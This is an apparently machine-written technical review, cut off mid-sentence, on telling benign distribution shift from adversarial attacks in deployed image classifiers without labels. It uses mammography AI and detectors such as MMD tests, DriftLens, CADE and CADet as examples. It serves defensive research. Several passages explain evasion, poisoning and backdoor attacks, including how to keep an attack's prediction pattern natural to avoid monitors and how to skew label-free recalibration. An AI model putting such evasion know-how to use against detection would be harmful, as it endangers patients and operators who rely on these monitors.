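# Telling benign distribution shift from adversarial data in deployed models without labels

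## The problem: the same alarm for two different causes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Most shifts have innocent causes. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists changes in lighting, sensors and the way people use a product. Other shifts come from an attacker, who alters inputs so that the model gets them wrong or plants data so that it learns something false. Operators should usually adapt to an innocent change and block an attack, but they often have to choose before anybody knows the correct answers for the new inputs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect shifts, and to tell attacks from innocent changes, using unlabelled inputs alone.

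Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated a Google classifier that scores mammograms for cancer and recalls a woman for further tests when her score passes a fixed threshold. It recalled 6.3% of women on images from an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% on images from a newer Hologic model. The team then ran the software silently beside the human readers at two London screening services, where it at first recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The threshold came from images taken around 2016, and the live images dated from late 2023.

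A change of this sort can happen overnight without anyone noticing. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade to image-processing software that was "hardly visible to the human eye", after which a screening AI recalled several times as many cases as before. The paper's own audit of 498 British mammography systems found seven scanner models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software.

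Now suppose the scanner is the same as yesterday, but somebody is tampering with the images. *Practical Fast Gradient Sign Attack against Mammographic Image Classifier* (2020) demonstrates an attack that adds a subtle disturbance to a mammogram to change the classifier's decision. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* used a generative network to rewrite the parts of the image that matter for diagnosis. The classifier then misclassified 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right. Five breast radiologists tried to pick out the altered images by eye and caught between 29% and 71% of them.

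Benign shift and adversarial data may set off much the same alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) altered images of handwritten digits and small photographs in several ways, then applied two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The best method compared the classifier's output probabilities on old and new images. With 1,000 new images, it detected an adversarial attack in 83% of trials, compared with 70% for slight rotations, translations and zooms and 90% for moderate ones, which ordinary changes of camera position could produce. The p-value from such a test measures the evidence that something changed, but carries no information about why.

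### What can change

Write $P$ for the reference distribution, which stands for normal conditions, and $Q$ for the distribution of the data that the deployed model now receives. Both cover pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, although the operator observes only $x$ after deployment. The literature distinguishes these changes:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, so $Q(x,y)=Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. A new scanner is roughly of this type.
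- Label shift: the proportions of the classes change but each class looks as it did, so $Q(x,y)=Q(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. Cancer might become more common among the women who attend.
- Concept drift: the same input now calls for a different answer, so $Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$. A new guideline might change which findings justify a recall.
- New classes: $Q$ gives positive probability to labels that do not occur under $P$, such as a type of lesion that was missing from the training data.

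Definitions of "concept drift" vary. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution and reserves "real concept drift" for a change in $P(y\mid x)$. Several changes can also occur together, as in the London trial, where the scanners, the mix of cases and the habits of the human readers had all changed since 2016.

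These definitions do not specify what causes a shift. If an attacker alters a mammogram so slightly that a radiologist would still give it the same diagnosis, the input changes but the correct label does not. Formally, that is a covariate shift, like the one caused by the new scanner.

### Adversarial examples and poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model fail. In the most studied version the attacker starts from a legitimate input $x$ with label $y$ and looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ as wrong as possible:

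$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel. With $\varepsilon=4/255$, no pixel changes by more than four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method, which Rabanser and colleagues used, finds a rough solution in one step by computing how the loss responds to each pixel and changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, reduces any change that exceeds the cap. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) calls PGD the standard first-order (gradient-based) attack.

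In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies adversarial examples as evasion, because they act on a trained model when it is used. In poisoning, the attacker changes what the model learns by adding or modifying some of the training data, either to damage the model's overall performance or to change its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data train the model to respond to a particular pattern, which the attacker later adds to any input they want the model to get wrong.

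A frozen model cannot learn from the inputs it receives in use, so evasion is the main worry. Many systems, however, keep learning. Under test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on the unlabelled stream it is classifying to keep up with shifts. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) points out that anyone who can send inputs can influence the model, because the procedure treats the stream as trustworthy.

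### Who caused it, and does it hurt?

Papers use "benign" to describe either a shift's effect or its cause. Rabanser and colleagues call a shift benign when it barely affects a model's performance and malignant when it damages it. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way for models of tabular data in *When to Trust a PFN*. In *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, the word refers to the cause. The benign shift there is a new collection of ordinary photographs, and its opposite is a set of attacked ones. From here on, a benign shift is a change that no attacker caused, and a harmful shift is one that lowers the model's accuracy, whatever its cause.

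The cause of a shift does not determine how much harm it does. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set the threshold of a cancer classifier on images from a Hologic scanner, then applied it to images from another maker's scanner. They measured performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect test scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The classifier scored 0.295 before its outputs were recalibrated for the new scanner and 0.651 after, so the change of scanner had removed more than half of its usable accuracy without any attack. On scanners from two other makers, recalibration barely changed the index, although the balance between missed cancers and false recalls had shifted there too.

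An attack can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* describes an attack that makes an adapting model misclassify only the intended victim sample. To avoid detection, it keeps the overall pattern of predictions natural. One wrong answer in 10,000 changes accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, so a monitor that tracks average performance would not flag it.

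| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | Photographs of familiar objects from new angles | A new scanner pushes scores past a fixed threshold |
| Attacker | A hidden trigger makes the model misclassify one chosen victim | Disturbed images reverse diagnoses on a large scale |

The top left cell has many examples. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of objects by viewing angle, using one half of the circle as reference data and the other half as new data. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift, also harmless to the classifier, between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$.

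A test for harm therefore can't replace a test for cause, because it would flag the scanner and miss the attack on a single victim.

### Why the verdict matters

A system that treats all unfamiliar data as adversarial would reject every image after a software update. A national screening programme would set off such alarms repeatedly, given how many software versions Mackenzie and colleagues found in use at once. Refusing to adapt also causes problems outside medicine. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs cite the grocery service Instacart, whose model for predicting what shops had in stock fell from 93% to 61% accuracy when genuine customers began stockpiling at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

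Adapting to every shift is no safer. The recalibration method of Roschewitz and colleagues needs no labels. It adjusts the classifier's scores on images from a new scanner until their distribution matches the one from the reference scanner, so that a score in the top 5% of new cases maps to a score in the top 5% of old ones. As few as 250 new cases sufficed. This works very well for a new scanner, but if an attacker could add a batch of very high-scoring images to those cases, real cancers would rank lower, the method would map them to lower scores, and some would drop below the threshold for recall. The attacker would not need to alter any patient's image. A real rise in the number of cancers would distort the mapping in the same direction, which is why the method suits a change of scanner better than a change of patients.

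Operators sometimes adapt to a shift that an attacker caused, as well as blocking the attacker's data. Spammers constantly change their wording to get past filters, as Cloudera Fast Forward Labs note, and the filters must relearn what spam looks like. They can do this because users report the spam that filters miss, which provides labels that don't come from the spammer. Without an independent source of labels, operators who retrain on the new data have to trust whoever sent it.

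### Working without labels or task signals

Labels would settle much of this, but they are often late, expensive or impossible to get. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quote an estimate that, for a system checking 500 million tweets a day for hate speech, labeling 0.5% of them would occupy 350 workers and cost $50,000 a day. Months can pass before a cardholder reports a fraud. A bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In the retrospective part of the mammography study, Kelly and colleagues followed women for up to 39 months to establish who had cancer. They could not wait for this in the live trial, so they used the recall rate as a proxy.

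Without labels, a monitor cannot track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it climbs, which would be the most direct approach. Task signals are also missing. In many experiments on continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks, the experimenter signals where each task begins. A deployed system gets no such signal when unfamiliar inputs come from a new product line or a new group of patients.

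Without labels, the operator still has the inputs, the features that the network computes from them, the model's outputs, and the order in which the inputs arrived. The operator also has a trusted reference set of inputs, collected under normal conditions, to compare with a recent group of inputs, or query batch. The reference set may have labels, since it dates from before deployment. It has to be free of the attacker's influence, because comparing the batch with a contaminated set can make an attack look normal.

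No test on unlabelled inputs can detect a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between inputs and correct answers, if $P(x)$ stays the same. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs give the example of a clothing shop's customer who moves from the tropics to Alaska. The shop's products and its records of the customer stay the same, but the correct answer to "is this coat relevant?" changes from no to yes. Even when the inputs do shift, only labels can confirm that their relation to the correct answers has changed.

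### Counting the errors

Most detectors score each batch of queries and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For example, an attack detector might give five benign batches the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four attacked batches the scores 4, 6, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 5.5, one of the five benign batches sets off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Three of the four attacked batches also set it off, so the power, or true-positive rate, is 75%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 would remove the false alarm but cut the power to 25%.

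AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random attacked batch scores higher than a random benign one. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attacked batch scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

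A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. In the mammography trial, the classifier's AUROC for cancer was 0.98 on both the old data and in live use, but at the fixed threshold it still recalled far too many women because the scores of healthy and sick patients had risen together. An attack detector can fail the same way when its benign inputs change.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose one batch in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign batches. Out of 100,000 batches, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and flag 999 benign batches, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

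The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as benign. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests at a significance level of 5%, which limits false alarms when $P$ and $Q$ are identical but not when the inputs have changed benignly. An alarm over the new viewing angles is correct for a shift detector but an error for an attack detector. *USAD* uses the second standard and measures false alarms on the fresh photographs. With that rate held at 1%, its two statistics caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the batches attacked with PGD. Those figures cover a single small benign shift, and a threshold that works for new photographs of the same ten classes could still fail when an engineer updates the scanner.

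## Comparing new inputs with old ones in a learned feature space

Most detectors pass every input through an encoder, a network that turns it into a vector of features, and apply a statistical test to compare the vectors from the reference set with those from the query batch. They do this because raw data such as pixels are a poor basis for comparison. In an X-ray, a patient who stands a centimetre further to the left changes almost every pixel, while an attack may change each by only a few brightness steps. Whether the test detects a shift depends heavily on which details of the input the features preserve.

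### Training an encoder without labels

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to match altered copies of the same input. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, used a standard recipe called SimCLRv2, which repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of images (1,024 in this case) and make two altered copies of each. Every copy is a random crop of between 8% and 100% of the image, and may also come out mirrored, blurred, recoloured or grey.
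2. Pass each copy through the encoder, which produces 2,048 features, and then through a small extra network, which reduces them to 128 numbers.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between copies. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
4. Adjust both networks so that copies of the same image become more similar and copies of different images less similar.

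After 800 passes through the training images, the team discarded the extra network and kept the encoder.

The fourth step works by reducing a loss. Write $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for the vectors of the two copies of image $i$, and $s$ for cosine similarity. The loss for image $i$ is then

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,z_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(z_i,z_j')/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}$$

The numerator grows with the similarity between the first copy and its partner, and the denominator sums the same quantity over every other copy in the batch. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from the batch, and the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

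The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the fraction. Suppose a batch holds only two images, and the first copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to each copy of the other image. With $\tau=1$, the fraction is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85, so training would keep pushing the two images apart. With $\tau=0.1$, the value used in *CADet*, the fraction is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. At a low temperature, most of the remaining loss comes from images that the encoder does not yet separate well.

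### What the features keep and lose

A classifier of handwritten digits can be perfectly accurate even if it maps every seven to the same point. An encoder that did this would have a high contrastive loss, because it could not distinguish the sevens in a batch. To lower the loss, it has to represent details that are unrelated to the class but that many shifts change, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes.

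*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tested this on medical images by changing the mix of patients or scanners in the query batch. One experiment cut the share of women among chest X-ray patients from 44% to 25%. Tests on features from the pneumonia classifier itself and from a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, both failed to detect the change, even with large batches. Tests on features from self-supervised encoders detected changes in the balance of men and women in 85% of trials on average with 250 images, and in all trials with 1,000. A self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet sometimes did better than one trained on the same kind of scan as the test data.

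Labels can still help if they mark the right distinctions. In *AutoSciDACT*, Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025) trained encoders for scientific data with supervised contrastive learning, which treats all inputs of the same class as copies of one another. One task was to detect diseased mouse livers in microscope images of tissue. For these images, they cite earlier work in which features learned with labels for organs and species (not diseases) beat features learned from altered copies alone.

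The alterations used in training determine what information a label-free encoder discards. If training randomly blurs and recolours the copies, the training loss is lowest when sharp and blurred versions of an image have the same features. A test on those features may respond weakly to a software update that changes the sharpness or contrast of every scan. The encoder can also keep information that the deployed model doesn't need. Two crops of one photograph usually share a background, so a patch of grass helps to match them even if the deployed model only needs to recognise the cow standing on it. A test on such features may raise an alarm when customers start taking photographs outdoors.

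Many operators now use large general-purpose encoders instead of training their own. CLIP learned by matching 400 million images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) reports better results with DINOv2 than with CLIP at telling real photographs from generated ones. The paper suggests that captions mostly describe a picture's content, so CLIP's features may retain less other information. But CLIP did about as well with a different similarity measure, so the choice of encoder doesn't fully explain the difference.

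The choice of encoder can change which of two batches looks more unusual. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used distances in feature space to judge how realistically various tools had edited photographs. With CLIP features, images from OpenAI's tool had the smallest average distance, at 46.5 compared with 53.7 for Qwen's. With DINOv3 features, Qwen's images had a smaller average distance than OpenAI's, at 85.4 compared with 96.8.

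### Encoders trained for drift

*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024) introduces MCD-DD, a detector whose encoder is trained on the assumption that inputs arriving close together usually come from the same conditions. MCD-DD divides the recent stream into short consecutive windows. It treats two random samples from the same window as a matching pair, and samples from the oldest and newest windows as a non-matching pair, after adding noise to one of them. It also makes harder non-matching pairs by adding a little noise to one of two samples from the same window. The detector averages the features of each sample and raises an alarm when the averages of two neighbouring windows are too far apart. It sets the threshold from the distances between samples of the same window, and the encoder keeps training as the stream continues.

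Wan and colleagues compared MCD-DD with a standard two-sample test on the raw measurements. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On artificial data with sudden changes, they report an F1 of 1.00 for MCD-DD and 0.48 for the standard test. When the data changed in small increments, the standard test did better, with 0.71 against 0.44. On real readings from mosquito sensors with sudden temperature changes, the scores were 0.59 and 0.53, and on recordings of brain activity neither method did much better than chance.

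The poor result on incremental change fits the design, since neighbouring windows differ only slightly when the change is slow. MCD-DD also has no fixed set of trusted inputs, so an attack that lasts long enough to fill the recent stream will eventually look normal.

CADE, a detector for malware and network intrusions, keeps a fixed record of known data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) designed it for analysts who have labelled examples of old malware families and need to notice programs that belong to none of them. It uses a contrastive autoencoder, a network that compresses each program into a short vector and then reconstructs the program from it. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and a contrastive term for each pair of programs. For two programs whose vectors are a distance $d$ apart, this term is $d^2$ if they belong to the same family and $\max(0,m-d)^2$ otherwise. This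 pulls vectors from the same family together and separates vectors from different families until they are at least $m$ apart.

For a new program $x$, CADE measures the distance $d_i(x)$ to the centroid, or average vector, of each family $i$. Some families are more spread out than others, so it compares this distance with those of the family's own members:

$$A(x)=\min_i\frac{|d_i(x)-\tilde d_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

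Here $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance of the family's training members from their centroid, and $\mathrm{MAD}_i$ measures how much those distances vary around the median. CADE flags a program as drift if it scores above 3.5. For example, suppose the nearest family has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5. A program 3 units from the centroid scores 2 and passes, while one 5 units away scores 6 and is flagged. CADE needs labels for the training programs but not for the new one. A high score means the program resembles no known family, which could be true of new malware or of an unusual but harmless application.

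### Testing whether two sets of features differ

CADE judges each input separately. A two-sample test looks at the whole batch, and can detect a change even when no single input is unusual. The test that researchers most often combine with contrastive features uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the features of the reference inputs and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ those of the query batch, and let $k$ be a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The usual estimate is

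$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the query batch, minus twice the average similarity between inputs in one and inputs in the other. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero.

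The function $k$, or kernel, affects which differences the test can detect. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used cosine similarity. With that kernel, MMD measures only the distance between the two sets' average directions, so it misses a change that leaves the average direction the same. Rabanser and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma}$, and set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points. With a Gaussian kernel and enough data, the test can detect any difference between the two feature distributions.

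Take two reference points with a similarity of 0.9 and two query points with a similarity of 0.8, and let every similarity across the two sets be 0.5. Then MMD squared is $0.9+0.8-2\times0.5=0.7$. To judge whether 0.7 is surprisingly large, a permutation test compares it with the values that arise when the labels "reference" and "query" are meaningless:

1. Compute MMD squared for the real split into reference and query inputs.
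2. Pool all the inputs and randomly divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD squared for this random split.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $B$ times, for example 500.
5. Count the random splits whose value is at least as large as the real one, and call the count $c$. The p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

If nothing has changed, the real split is one more random split, so its value is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values. A test that raises an alarm when the p-value is at most 0.05 will then give false alarms at most 5% of the time. Guille-Escuret and colleagues stress the added 1 in the formula, because without it the test can return a p-value of exactly zero by chance.

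The four points in the example can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. The real split gives 0.7, and the other two each give $0.5+0.5-2\times0.675=-0.35$. The real split ranks first, but with only three splits the p-value cannot fall below 1/3, however different the two pairs are. With three points on each side there are ten splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. With four on each side there are 35 splits, and the p-value can drop below 0.05. Real features are noisy, so a useful test needs a much larger batch.

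The shuffling has to keep related inputs together. Each mammography exam in the dataset of Roschewitz and colleagues consists of four similar images of the same woman. The team shuffled whole exams because shuffling the images separately would have raised the false-alarm rate. Shuffling consecutive video frames separately would cause the same problem. Even a correct p-value covers only one test, so an operator who tests every hour will accumulate false alarms.

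With small batches, the comparison is also noisier because the query inputs enter the random splits. Guille-Escuret and colleagues proposed a variant that shuffles only trusted inputs but needs twice as many of them. For batches of three ImageNet photographs attacked with PGD, the standard version had an AUROC of 0.35, which is worse than chance, and the variant reached 0.71.

A simpler alternative tests one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap, across all values of the feature, between the share of reference inputs and the share of query inputs below that value. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 features and a significance level of 0.05, detecting a shift requires at least one p-value below $0.05/32$, or about 0.0016. Rabanser and colleagues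 expected this correction to weaken the method, but found that it did about as well as MMD.

### How many inputs a test needs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Years after its release, other researchers collected a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, and tried to match the original as closely as possible. Classifiers still made more mistakes on the new photographs, and nobody was sure whether the photographs differed or the classifiers were tuned too closely to the old test set. Guille-Escuret and colleagues applied MMD to random samples from each set, with 500 random splits and a significance level of 5%. They compared a contrastive encoder with a network trained with labels. The table gives the share of trials in which the difference between the two sets was statistically significant.

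| Images from each set | Contrastive features | Supervised features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 33% | 14% |
| 200 | 70% | 31% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The test would reject in 5% of trials if the collections were identical, and with 50 images it rejected only slightly more often. At 200 images the contrastive features more than doubled the power. The best earlier method in the comparison, which trained its own kernel on part of the data, reached 74% with 2,000 images. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the *CADet* encoder had also learned from ImageNet. But both columns of the table come from the same test, so the gap between them is good evidence that the encoder matters.

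Bright-Thonney and colleagues detected the same difference using only four features per image. They fitted a model to tell the query inputs from the reference inputs and measured how well it succeeded, instead of using MMD. With 1,500 images from CIFAR-10.1, the result was more than ten standard deviations above what they would expect by chance for five of the six kernel widths they tried. Their method did better than MMD on particle-physics data and on images, about the same on gravitational-wave data, and worse on the tissue images, which were the smallest dataset.

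Smaller batches can be enough when the shift is larger. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) describes classifiers trained on one collection of aerial photographs and monitored on others. A small network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections. The researchers ran tests from two open-source libraries on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images, using features from just before the network's final layer. Detection generally improved with batch size. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance detected little until the batches grew. These rates count only shifted batches, so they do not measure how often the tests would have flagged ordinary ones.

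Almansour and Tonguz also tried six detectors that judge one image at a time. Their AUROCs were only between 0.71 and 0.77, and at thresholds with a true-positive rate of 95%, their false-positive rates were at least 83%. There is a mathematical reason why single images are so hard. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, apply a classical result about the best possible detector when normal and shifted inputs are equally common. Its error rate is

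$$\tfrac12\big(1-\|P-Q\|_{TV}\big)$$

where the total variation distance $\|P-Q\|_{TV}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the distance is 0.1, even a perfect detector misjudges 45% of single images. Weak evidence from many images adds up, which is why a test on 500 of them can succeed.

Gabetni and colleagues use this fact to label individual images using a large unlabelled pool. They take features from the sixth block of a vision transformer, because its middle layers represent changes in image style well. They label the images nearest to the trusted set as normal and those furthest from it as shifted. They then add nearby images to both groups step by step, and stop when the variety within the shifted group levels off. A classifier trained on the resulting groups did about as well as one trained with correct labels.

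A test also has less power when only part of the batch has changed. Rabanser and colleagues used the classifier's outputs on batches of 1,000 images and detected 84% of shifts that affected every image, but 54% of those that affected one image in ten. An attacker can exploit this by mixing a few altered images with many ordinary ones. Larger samples and better features partly offset the loss of power. Bright-Thonney and colleagues could detect some entirely new classes when those classes made up about 1% of the data.

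### Pixels, outputs or features

In October 2026, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol reproduced part of the benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. Their detection rates were on average within about five percentage points of the originals. Two KS tests, one on pixels and one on random combinations of pixels, detected none of the attacks when given batches of 1,000 adversarial images made from CIFAR-10. An MMD test detected 7%, which is one trial in 15 and about what false alarms alone would produce. Pullu and colleagues explain that the attack moves images across the classifier's decision boundary but barely changes the distribution of any individual pixel. The same tests detected about 60% of the shifts that combined rotated, moved or enlarged images with a change in the mix of classes.

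The attack is much easier to detect in the classifier's outputs, because it is designed to change them. Rabanser and colleagues detected 83% of attacked batches across CIFAR-10 and MNIST by testing those outputs, but only 40% by applying MMD to the features of an untrained autoencoder. They warn that none of their methods is a defence against the strongest attacks. An encoder maps many different inputs to the same features, so someone who knows the encoder can change the inputs without changing the features.

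Tests on a classifier's outputs often miss changes that don't directly affect those outputs. When Roschewitz and colleagues altered the balance of men and women among X-ray patients, tests on the pneumonia classifier's outputs detected the change less than 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. With 250 exams, output tests detected 25% of changes in mammography scanner, while tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. Output tests did better than feature tests when the share of sick patients changed, because that directly affects the classifier's outputs. Feature tests missed more than half of these changes even with 1,000 images.

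The obvious remedy is to test both the classifier's outputs and the learned features. Roschewitz and colleagues ran a KS test on the predicted probability of each class and an MMD test on self-supervised features, then corrected for the number of tests. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every type of shift they tried more than 80% of the time. It needs no extra training, since the classifier is already in use and a ready-made encoder is good enough.

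Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, designed a faster test for systems that process large amounts of text, images or audio. Their detector, DriftLens, takes features from inside the deployed classifier and describes them only by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, as if they followed a bell curve in many dimensions. It then computes the Fréchet distance between the reference data $b$ and the current window $w$:

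$$\|\mu_b-\mu_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_b+\Sigma_w-2\sqrt{\Sigma_b\Sigma_w}\big)$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 3, the distance is $1+4=5$. DriftLens also computes the distance separately for each predicted class, so the operator can see which classes changed most.

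DriftLens beat four standard tests, including MMD and KS, in 15 of 17 experiments, and took at most 0.2 seconds per window. Most of the experiments introduced a class absent from the model's training data, such as science news for a classifier trained only on world, business and sports news. Comparing only means and covariances would miss a change that alters neither. A classifier's features may also omit details that a self-supervised encoder keeps.

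To set the threshold, Greco and colleagues draw 10,000 random windows from data known to be normal, measure their distances, discard the largest 1% and use the largest that remains. About one normal window in a hundred will exceed the threshold, as long as conditions stay the same.

### From a change to its cause

Roschewitz and colleagues also tried to identify the type of shift. When their combined test raises an alarm, they estimate the proportions of sick and healthy patients in the query batch from the classifier's outputs. They then resample the labelled reference set to match those proportions and compare the features again. They attribute the shift to the mix of diagnoses if the difference disappears, and to a change in the images themselves if it remains. A further test on the outputs shows whether both changed. With 1,000 images, they correctly identified 95% of changes in the mix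 of diagnoses and 85% of cases where both changed.

This helps an operator choose a correction. But the method cannot tell a new scanner from a new group of patients, so the paper suggests using records of the equipment and the patients. The method was also not designed for attacks. An imperceptible attack is formally a covariate shift, so even if the method worked as intended, it would put the attack in the same category as a new scanner. It might not even do that, because it estimates the mix of diagnoses from outputs that the attacker has changed.

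An operator cannot tell the cause of a shift from its size either. Bright-Thonney and colleagues also tested CIFAR-5m, a set of images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. These images differed from the originals by only about 2.3 standard deviations, compared with more than ten for the real photographs in CIFAR-10.1. An operator who ranked the two batches by how unusual they looked would have been more suspicious of the real photographs.

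Experiments by Guille-Escuret and colleagues show the same limit for MMD with contrastive features. They compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with three kinds of 20-image batches. The AUROC was 0.976 for unfamiliar objects, 0.995 for plants and 0.988 for ImageNet photographs attacked with PGD. Supervised features gave only 0.575 for the attacked photographs, so the contrastive encoder greatly improved the detection of attacks. But the test flagged the plants just as readily, so an alarm could mean either a new task or an attack.

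## Separating new classes from perturbed inputs by contrastive similarity

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also built CADet, a detector that takes two measurements of a single image. The first drops mostly for attacked images and the second mostly for new classes. CADet adds the two and raises the same alarm in both cases, but an operator who looked at them separately would have some evidence about the cause.

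### Two similarities for one image

CADet uses the same contrastive encoder as the batch tests, a ResNet-50 (a standard mid-sized image network) trained on ImageNet without labels. It processes a test image in five steps:

1. Make 50 altered copies of the image. Each is a random crop that keeps 75% of the picture, and some are mirrored.
2. Encode the copies and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of them. This is the in-similarity.
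3. Compare every copy with 50 altered copies of each of 300 held-out normal images, and average again. This is the out-similarity.
4. Multiply the out-similarity by a fixed weight and add it to the in-similarity. A low total is suspicious.
5. Compare the total with those of 2,000 other normal images to get a p-value.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the copies of the test image, $r^{(k)}_1,\dots,r^{(k)}_n$ those of the $k$-th of $K$ held-out images, and $s$ the cosine similarity of their features. Then

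$$m_{in}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s(x_i,x_j),\qquad m_{out}=\frac{1}{n^2K}\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j}s\big(x_i,r^{(k)}_j\big)$$

The paper prints $n(n+1)$ as the divisor of the first sum, which must be a mistake. With that divisor, the average for 50 copies could not exceed 0.961, but the paper reports 0.972 for normal images.

The in-similarity of a normal photograph is close to 1 because the encoder was trained to match altered copies of the same image. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that an adversarial perturbation impairs this matching. The attacker tunes the perturbation to the exact pixels of the full image. Cropping removes part of the perturbation and shifts the rest, so the perturbation probably distorts the features of each copy differently. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant has no such perturbation, so the encoder still produces similar features for two crops of it, even if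 the species was not in the training data.

The out-similarity should show the opposite pattern. An attacked photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so most of its features stay close to those of normal photographs. An image from a new class may contain shapes and textures that are rare in the training data, which puts it further from the 300 held-out images.

The weight is necessary because the two measurements vary by very different amounts. Among normal images, the in-similarity has a variance of 0.000083 and the out-similarity a variance of 0.0017, about 20 times as much. In a plain sum, the out-similarity would drown out the other measurement. CADet therefore uses

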